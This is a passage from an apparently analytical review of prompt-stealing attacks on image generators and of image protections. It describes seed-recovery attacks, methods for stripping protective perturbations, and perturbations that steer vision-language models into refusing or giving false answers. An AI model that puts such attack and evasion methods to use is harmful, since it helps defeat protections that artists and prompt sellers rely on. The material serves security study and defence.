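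The proof correctly uses the fact that the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, but it wrongly assumes that a miss requires the confidence to fall by at least 0.5. A picture that starts at 0.70 needs a fall of only 0.20. The theorem does give a necessary condition for a fall of 0.5, which would cause a miss from any starting confidence, but many misses need a much smaller fall.

Moving farther than 2/‖w‖ doesn't guarantee a miss either, because moving at right angles to w leaves the confidence unchanged. The theorem's dependence on ‖w‖ is also misleading, because doubling both w and b halves the theorem's distance without moving the boundary.

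Even a corrected theorem would give limited assurance, because it is about the distance between the encoder's vectors, and a perturbation can change those vectors greatly without visibly changing the picture.

### Recovering the seed from a picture

A generated picture depends on the seed as well as the prompt, so an attacker who doesn't know the seed has more trouble judging a candidate prompt by generating a picture from it. Mächtle and colleagues tested this on 1,000 Lexica prompts, changing either one modifier or the seed. The median LPIPS difference from the original picture was about 0.4 for the modifier and 0.7 for the seed. The median CLIP distance (1 minus CLIP similarity) was 0.12 for the modifier and 0.19 for the seed. A wrong seed can therefore hide the improvement from a correct modifier, especially when the attacker compares layout or exact visual detail.

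A seed is easy to find if there are few possible values. Software usually creates the starting noise with a pseudorandom number generator, which produces the same numbers each time it receives the same seed. The CPU generator in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, uses only the last 32 bits of the seed, so there are only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values, however long a seed the user enters. Mächtle and colleagues found this limit in several popular image tools, including ComfyUI, InvokeAI and some configurations of Hugging Face's Diffusers library. The reference code for Stable Diffusion 3.5 chose from only 100,000 seeds.

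Their tool, SeedSnitch, searches for the seed without knowing the prompt or generating any pictures. It first uses the diffusion model's image encoder to compress the showcase into an array z. For each seed s, it creates the starting noise n(s) and computes the average squared difference:

D(s) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ( zᵢ − nᵢ(s) )²

N is the number of values in each array. Denoising leaves a faint trace of the starting noise in the finished picture, so the correct seed gives the smallest difference. Even a very weak trace can stand out. If the 32,768 values were independent, the highest correlation between the picture and the noise from any of 4.3 billion wrong seeds would be only about 0.03.

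To save time, SeedSnitch first compares only 8,192 values, then checks the best candidates on 32,768. A search of the full range took 140 minutes on two server processors, at about 510,000 seeds a second.

Mächtle and colleagues tested the method in three ways:

| Images | Candidate seeds | Correct seed found |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 new Stable Diffusion 3.5 images | 100,000 | 100% |
| 895 images from CivitAI, an image-sharing site | The true seed and 100,000 others | 95% |
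| 50 CivitAI images with noise known to come from a CPU | All 2³² | 100% |

Their headline result, 95% of seeds in 140 minutes each, combines the last two tests. The 95% comes from the much smaller search, while the full search used only images that an earlier test had shown to have CPU-generated noise. With 50 successes in 50 attempts, a failure rate of up to about 6% is still plausible.

The 50 images were JPEG files downloaded from CivitAI, so the trace of the seed survived that site's compression. Mächtle and colleagues did not crop, resize, blur or perturb images themselves to test whether recovery would fail. They suspect that later editing explains part of the 5% miss rate in the CivitAI test, but software that creates the noise differently may also be a cause. A seller who knows the seed could also compute a perturbation that weakens the trace, though none of these studies tried this.

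### Using the seed to recover the prompt

PromptPirate, the attack by Mächtle and colleagues, uses the recovered seed in a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the better candidates, combines them and makes random changes. PromptStealer's captioning model supplies the subject, unless the attacker already knows it. The search begins with 150 random sets of three to twelve modifiers, drawn from those that appear in at least 1% of the Lexica training prompts. It generates a picture from each set with the recovered seed and compares the picture's compressed array with that of the showcase. After 25 rounds, or about 3,750 pictures, it returns the best set.

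Mächtle and colleagues compared attacks by generating pictures from the original and recovered prompts with the same new seeds. They averaged the scores over 100 Lexica prompts and five seeds, and reported LPIPS as a similarity, so higher is better on every measure.

| Attack | LPIPS, known subject | CLIP, known subject | Text, known subject | LPIPS, unknown subject | CLIP, unknown subject | Text, unknown subject |
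|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptStealer | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| PH2P | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| PromptPirate | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.51 |

PromptPirate produced the closest pictures when the subject was known. When it had to infer the subject, its lead was small, and in CLIP similarity it only tied with CLIP Interrogator. PromptStealer recovered more of the wording in both cases.

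The attack takes about 62 minutes per image on an Nvidia A100 graphics card. At the rental price of $1.79 an hour that Deng and colleagues use, this costs about $1.86, less than the average prompt. The seed search costs extra. The attacker must also know the image generator, its settings and how it creates noise, which limits the attack mainly to open models.

In a separate test on 50 prompts, Mächtle and colleagues gave PromptPirate a wrong seed, and its scores fell by an average of only 5%. They take this as evidence that the correct seed is essential. But a 5% fall would lower PromptPirate's LPIPS similarity from 0.52 to 0.49, still above PromptStealer's 0.47, and its CLIP similarity from 0.83 to 0.79, slightly below PromptStealer's 0.80. These estimates combine different samples, but they suggest that the genetic search can recover much of the style without the seed.

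### What larger seeds would change

Mächtle and colleagues propose replacing the 32-bit generator with ChaCha20, a cryptographic generator, and using 256-bit seeds. Users could still save a seed and reproduce a picture. Creating the noise would take about eight times as long, but this step accounts for at most 0.037% of the total generation time, so users would not notice.

Even a 64-bit seed would make a full search impractical, because trying every value at SeedSnitch's speed on the same hardware would take about 1.1 million years. But the software would have to choose the seed randomly. Some CivitAI users had seeds below 512, probably typed by hand, and an attacker would try such values first. PyTorch's existing security extension doesn't solve the problem, because the mode that lets users set a seed still starts from 32 bits.

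A larger seed space would stop SeedSnitch, but at most it would remove the part of PromptPirate's performance that depends on the seed. It would not affect attacks that never look for the seed, including CLIP Interrogator, PromptStealer and PROVE, the attack by Mallick and colleagues. Attacks that test prompts with a generator can also do well without the seed, as PromptThief did on DALL·E 3, probably because it compares style instead of exact layout. Mächtle and colleagues' claim that their countermeasure would make optimisation-based prompt stealing ineffective is therefore too strong.

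Estimating the noise directly, as Dualin does, also avoids the seed search, but such estimates may be too rough to help PromptPirate. When Mächtle and colleagues estimated the noise with a different, gradient-based method, the average squared error was 1.00, compared with 2.00 for random noise. They calculated that this error would have to be below about 0.1 for changes in modifiers to outweigh it.

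In *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop*, Xu, Zhang and Shi (2025) had already trained a classifier to identify which of 1,024 seeds produced an image when the noise was generated on a GPU, so GPU noise leaves a trace as well as CPU noise. The 32-bit limit matters because it makes trying every seed practical.

### Whether developers have fixed the flaw

Mächtle and colleagues reported the flaw to the affected projects and published after a 45-day disclosure period. Hugging Face acknowledged the report but planned no immediate change, and the developers of Easy Diffusion discussed the flaw with the researchers. The other projects had not replied.

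There is no sign of a general fix since then. In mid-December, huntr's list of ComfyUI security reports, *comfyanonymous / comfyui*, still marked the October 2025 seed report as pending. Hugging Face's *Reproducibility* guide for Diffusers 0.38, available in June 2026, recommends always using a CPU generator, the setting with the 32-bit limit, when users need repeatable results. A third-party copy of ComfyUI's code on Hugging Face in April 2026 also created its noise on the CPU with PyTorch's standard generator, although the copy may not match the latest official release.

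Developers may hesitate to switch generators because every saved seed would then produce a different picture, but they could keep the old generator as an option for existing work. A fix would protect only new pictures, and an attacker could still search for the seeds of showcase images already online.

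## Indirect evidence from other image protections

Researchers have also tested perturbations meant to stop image generators from copying an artist's style or editing a photograph, and others meant to stop vision-language models from answering questions about an image. These protections target some of the same networks as the defences against prompt recovery. The tests also include attackers who clean an image before using it, a step the main prompt-recovery studies leave out.

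### Protections against style copying and editing

| Protection | What it tries to prevent | Main effect of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Glaze | Copying an artist's style | Moves the picture's features towards an unrelated style |
| Mist | Copying a style or subject | Disrupts the diffusion model's image encoder and noise predictor |
| Anti-DreamBooth | Training a generator on someone's pictures | Disrupts the noise predictor |
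| PhotoGuard | Editing a photograph | Moves the image encoder's output towards a chosen target |

According to the University of Cambridge, people have downloaded Glaze and NightShade, a related tool meant to spoil images as training data, almost nine million times in total.

Mist is the protection most relevant to prompt sellers because researchers have tested it against textual inversion, which reproduced style better than the other early attacks. But Mist targets a diffusion model, so its perturbation might not affect a captioner or a vision-language model.

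Style copying usually requires several pictures, and the generator may learn any perturbation that cleaning leaves behind, or any damage it causes, as part of the style. Prompt recovery can start with one picture and requires only an accurate description of it. Cleaning that lowers image quality should therefore hinder prompt recovery less than it hinders style copying.

### Cleaning protected images

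In 2024, Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr showed that simple processing could defeat Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Their method, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to an image and then redraws it with a diffusion-based upscaler. Glaze's developers confirmed that the method greatly weakened version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0, and they released version 2.1 in response. They objected that it also removes original details, especially in faces and textured art, but found that the attackers' own code produced better images than the developers' first reimplementation.

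The Glaze developers also argued that imperfect protection is still useful, as with virus scanners and spam filters, because artists can update the tool and protect their images again. Such updates help a prompt seller less, since an attacker needs only one saved copy of an old showcase image.

Later attacks used networks trained to recognise the perturbations. The protection tools are public, so an attacker can protect their own pictures and train a network on the pairs of clean and protected versions. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) detected 99.98% of NightShade images this way without flagging any clean ones, and then removed the perturbations. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) helps explain why this works. Glaze and NightShade concentrate their changes in patterns already prominent in the artwork, and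 a network can learn to reconstruct such regular changes.

An attacker could train a similar network on images protected with PromptGuard or TokenGuard. Unlike a retrained PromptStealer, it would produce a cleaned image that any prompt-recovery attack could use.

Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, needed no training at all. They gave protected pictures to general image-to-image models with instructions such as "Denoise the image". These are some of their results:

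| Protection | Measure | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable, against face editing | Reconstructed faces with the right identity | 0% | 78% |
| Mist, against training on Van Gogh paintings | Generated pictures with Van Gogh among CLIP's top three styles | 1.3% | 74.6% |
| SIREN, for tracing images used in training | Generated pictures traced to protected images | 100% | 1.6% |
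| VINE, an invisible watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 87.8% |

Even an ordinary blur restored the right identity in 63% of the UnGANable tests. Recovery from Mist was incomplete, because CLIP ranked Van Gogh first for only 4.1% of the cleaned pictures. The top-three rate still exceeded the 48.2% for INSIGHT, a method designed specifically to remove such protections.

VINE lasted better, probably because it uses broad, gradual changes instead of fine detail. But much of its signal lay near the edges of the picture, and cropping away 0.7% of the image cut detection to 6.6%. A defence against prompt recovery might also last longer if it used broad changes and spread them across the picture.

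Pleimling and colleagues also tested Mist against textual inversion, using 20 sets of five cat pictures. People compared the generated images in pairs and preferred those made from pictures cleaned with GPT-4o to those made from pictures cleaned with noisy upscaling or LightShed. In more than 80% of comparisons, they judged the GPT-4o images a better fit to the description than images made from unprotected pictures.

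This is weak evidence that GPT-4o removed Mist's protection. Participants showed no significant preference between images from unprotected pictures and images from Mist-protected ones, so Mist may have had little effect to remove. With only about 20 pairs per condition, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. GPT-4o may have scored well mainly because it redrew the source pictures attractively.

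Such redrawing can remove film grain or rough brushwork along with the perturbation, which leaves less evidence for the corresponding prompt modifiers. The attacker can reduce this risk by recovering prompts from both the cleaned and uncleaned files, generating pictures from them, and comparing those pictures with the showcase by eye.

A defender can try to make a perturbation survive cleaning by including the cleaning step when computing it. When Pleimling and colleagues did this for UnGANable, the protection survived cleaning on only 17% of 17 images where it had previously failed. For SIREN, cleaning still reduced tracing from 99% to zero. In both cases, the added step seemed to stop the optimisation from making progress. These tests used one straightforward way of including the cleaner, so they don't rule out a better one.

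### Edits that follow the prompt more closely

*Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (Tang, Ayambem and colleagues, 2025) found that protection could make an edit match its prompt better. The researchers edited clean and protected images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used two automatic measures to score how well each result matched the prompt. The table gives the share of images for which the protected version scored at least as high as the clean one on each measure.

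| Protection and task | CLIP-S | PAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, small change of content | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| PhotoGuard, large change of content | 61.5% | 67.8% |
| PhotoGuard, new style for a photograph | 77.5% | 68.4% |
| Mist, new style for an artwork | 54.2% | 56.9% |
| Glaze, new style for an artwork | 54.1% | 56.9% |

Tang and colleagues attribute this to the way diffusion models edit, replacing noisy areas with content that fits the prompt. A perturbation may therefore let the model change the picture more freely. Random noise with a standard deviation of 5 brightness levels also improved the average match in content edits, which supports this explanation.

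The scores do not measure how much of the original picture an edit preserves. An edit that replaced the whole photograph could match the prompt perfectly and still be useless to someone who wanted to change one detail. The figures for Mist and Glaze are also not far above half, and they include ties.

This effect is unlikely to carry over to prompt recovery, because the attack has to infer the prompt from the picture and has no editing prompt to guide the model.

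*DIA* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2025) presents an editing protection designed to disrupt inversion, the backward calculation of an image's starting noise. Dualin uses this kind of calculation to recover a showcase image's layout. *DIA* tests the perturbation on 700 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4, changing each pixel value by at most 0.05. The tests cover nine combinations of inversion and editing methods. In the combination where the stronger version had the largest effect, it lowered the match between edit and prompt (CLIP similarity times 100) from 25.5 to 15.1, while PhotoGuard lowered it to 21.7 and Glaze to 24.1. In two of the nine combinations, the *DIA* perturbation did not lower the score.

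Such a perturbation might make the recovered layout less accurate, but it would not necessarily hide the prompt, because Dualin recovers the prompt using a vision-language model and CLIP. Hong and colleagues show examples in which JPEG compression and cropping weakened the protection only slightly, but they acknowledge that it transfers poorly to other models and remains vulnerable to cleaning.

### Making a vision-language model refuse

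Protections against vision-language models are a closer match to prompt recovery, because an attacker can simply ask such a model for a prompt. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Leave My Images Alone*, introduced ImageProtector, a perturbation that makes a model refuse to analyse a picture. The defender chooses a refusal, such as "Sorry, I can't assist with that request", and minimises:

L(δ) = −Σₘ Σ_q log pₘ( R | x + δ, q ), with every value of δ between −ε and ε

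Here x is the image, δ is the perturbation, R is the refusal, and pₘ is the probability that model m answers question q with R. The defender computes the perturbation on up to 50 practice questions so that it also works for other questions.

With ε at 8/255, the same limit as PromptGuard's, six open models refused an average of 86% of questions about the pictures, with individual models averaging between 81% and 93%. When the defender knew the exact question in advance, the overall average rose to 95%. A prompt seller could probably get fairly close to 95%, since requests for a description or a prompt are easy to predict. Against LLaVA-1.5, computing the perturbation took about 46 GPU-minutes per image for general questions and 10 for a known question.

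Shao and colleagues also tested ways to remove the effect. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, or about 5 brightness levels, reduced refusals from more than 90% to almost zero. DiffPure, which adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, reduced them to below 20% in one step and almost zero in two. These treatments lowered the model's accuracy on clean images from 92% to about 80%. Retraining the model on protected images for three rounds left refusals at about 60%.

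Shao and colleagues regard the lost accuracy as a serious problem for the attacker. It would be serious for someone who scans huge numbers of photographs automatically and has to treat them all alike. But a prompt thief would see the refusal, clean only that image, and perhaps combine several descriptions made with different random noise. The thief could also switch to another model.

### Giving a false answer instead

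A plausible but false description would be harder to notice than a refusal. Shao and colleagues note that their method could use any response as its target, so a seller could in principle choose as the target a prompt with the right subject but the wrong style.

One of their comparisons suggests that a perturbation can make a model answer wrongly instead of refusing. An older method, which they adapted for the test, made LLaVA-1.5 refuse only 2% of questions but reduced its accuracy from 92% to 48%. However, these were short answers to questions about a picture, whereas a false prompt would have to stay believable over dozens of words.

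Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Answer It or Not?*, made the perturbation's effect depend on the question. Their method, ProAda, is designed to make a model answer "Unknown" to questions about private details while still answering other questions correctly. It alternates between two losses, one for each kind of question. It also shifts the vectors of the private questions while computing the perturbation, which helps the perturbation work when those questions are worded differently.

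On 200 pictures, with ε at 16/255, BLIP-2 answered "Unknown" to 93.0% of private questions and kept its original answer, or one very close to it, for 92.4% of general questions. The calculation used only a fifth of the private questions and a twentieth of the general ones. A seller might use the same approach to hide the style of a showcase image while still letting models describe its subject, for example to blind buyers.

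The success rate can depend heavily on the choice of false answer. On private questions, it was 99.0% when the target answer was "0" but only 35.5% when the target was "metaphor". Bai and colleagues found no clear link between the success rate and the answer's length or meaning, so results for "Unknown" give little indication of how well a longer false prompt would work.

### Transfer to models the defender has not used

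ProAda's success fell sharply on other models. Perturbations computed on BLIP-2 changed the answers to 53.8% of private questions on InstructBLIP, 37.3% on MiniGPT-4 and 10.4% on LLaVA-1.5. Any different answer counted as a success. InstructBLIP gave the intended answer, "Unknown", in only 9.6% of cases, or 17.3% with a different loss.

The pattern fits the idea that a shared image encoder helps a perturbation transfer. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 normally use the same encoder, EVA-CLIP, while LLaVA-1.5 uses a different version of CLIP. The low score for LLaVA-1.5 suggests that a related encoder is not enough. PromptGuard likewise lost its effect when the attacker switched to a larger BLIP.

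*Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest counterexample, CloakDiff, which is designed for a defender with no access to the attacker's model. A diffusion model redraws the picture using three losses. One moves the picture's CLIP vector towards that of a different picture, another changes the links between regions and words, and the third preserves the links between regions so that the layout stays similar. A reversible network then hides the original picture inside the protected copy so that the owner can recover it.

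Lu and colleagues tested nine open models and compared each model's captions for the original and protected pictures. The scores below measure overlap in wording (ROUGE-L) on one of the study's two image collections. Identical captions would score 100, and lower scores suggest stronger protection.

| Model | CloakDiff | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 63 | 68 |
| UniDiffuser | 35 | 45 |
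| LLaVA | 46 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 46 | 68 |

The Qwen2.5-VL result is the most informative because Shao and colleagues list the model's image encoder as a redesigned network, not a version of CLIP. CloakDiff therefore seems to transfer beyond the family of encoders it targets. However, in Mallick and colleagues' tests, a small perturbation aimed at CLIP hardly affected PROVE, which also uses Qwen2.5-VL.

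The two findings may be compatible. CloakDiff redraws the picture without a fixed limit on how much each pixel value can change, so it can change more of the content. The findings also rely on different measures. "A dog runs across the grass" and "a puppy is running on a lawn" share few words, but an image generator would draw much the same scene from either. Lu and colleagues compared CloakDiff only with other computed perturbations, so it is unclear how much a harmless edit would lower the scores.

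This objection applies less to a test by Lu and colleagues, who asked three models to infer personal attributes such as sex, income and occupation from pictures. The perturbation reduced performance by about 41% on average across the 15 published pairs of scores, slightly less than the 45% they reported. Performance fell by 37% for Qwen2.5-VL alone, so the perturbation did more than change the wording of captions.

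CloakDiff would still be awkward for a prompt seller. If redrawing the showcase changes its style, buyers no longer see exactly what the prompt produces. The hidden original adds a risk because anyone who obtains the recovery network can extract a nearly perfect copy and run any attack on it. JPEG compression lowers the quality of the recovered copy but leaves it usable. The seller could avoid this risk by skipping the hiding step, which would also make the protection slightly stronger on most measures.

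The three protections against vision-language models compare as follows:

| | ImageProtector | ProAda | CloakDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit per pixel value | 8/255 | 16/255 | No fixed limit |
| Models | Six open models | BLIP-2, then three unseen open models | Nine open models |
| Effect without access to the attacker's model | Shao and colleagues call the need for access a key limitation | Changed 10% to 54% of private answers | Changed captions on all nine models |
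| Effect of cleaning | Weak noise or DiffPure removed nearly all refusals | Success fell from 93% to 62% after rotation and to 80–82% after four other edits | DiffPure, reduced colour depth and compression had only a marginal effect |

CloakDiff may resist cleaning better because it uses a diffusion model to make changes that look like ordinary image content instead of noise. The edits used against ProAda did not include compression, and Shao and colleagues did not test JPEG compression on ImageProtector. None of the three studies tried cleaning with a general image-to-image model, which Pleimling and colleagues found very effective elsewhere.

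The three studies also did not test transfer to commercial models. Shao and colleagues deliberately focused on open models, which make mass analysis cheap, and expect protection against closed models to need substitute models or many queries. In Deng and colleagues' prompt-recovery tests, TokenGuard had almost no effect on GPT-4o, but its changes were much more tightly limited than CloakDiff's. CloakDiff's results on Qwen2.5-VL make it plausible that a stronger edit would also mislead a commercial model. Asking several commercial models to recover prompts from CloakDiff images, before and after cleaning, would test this.
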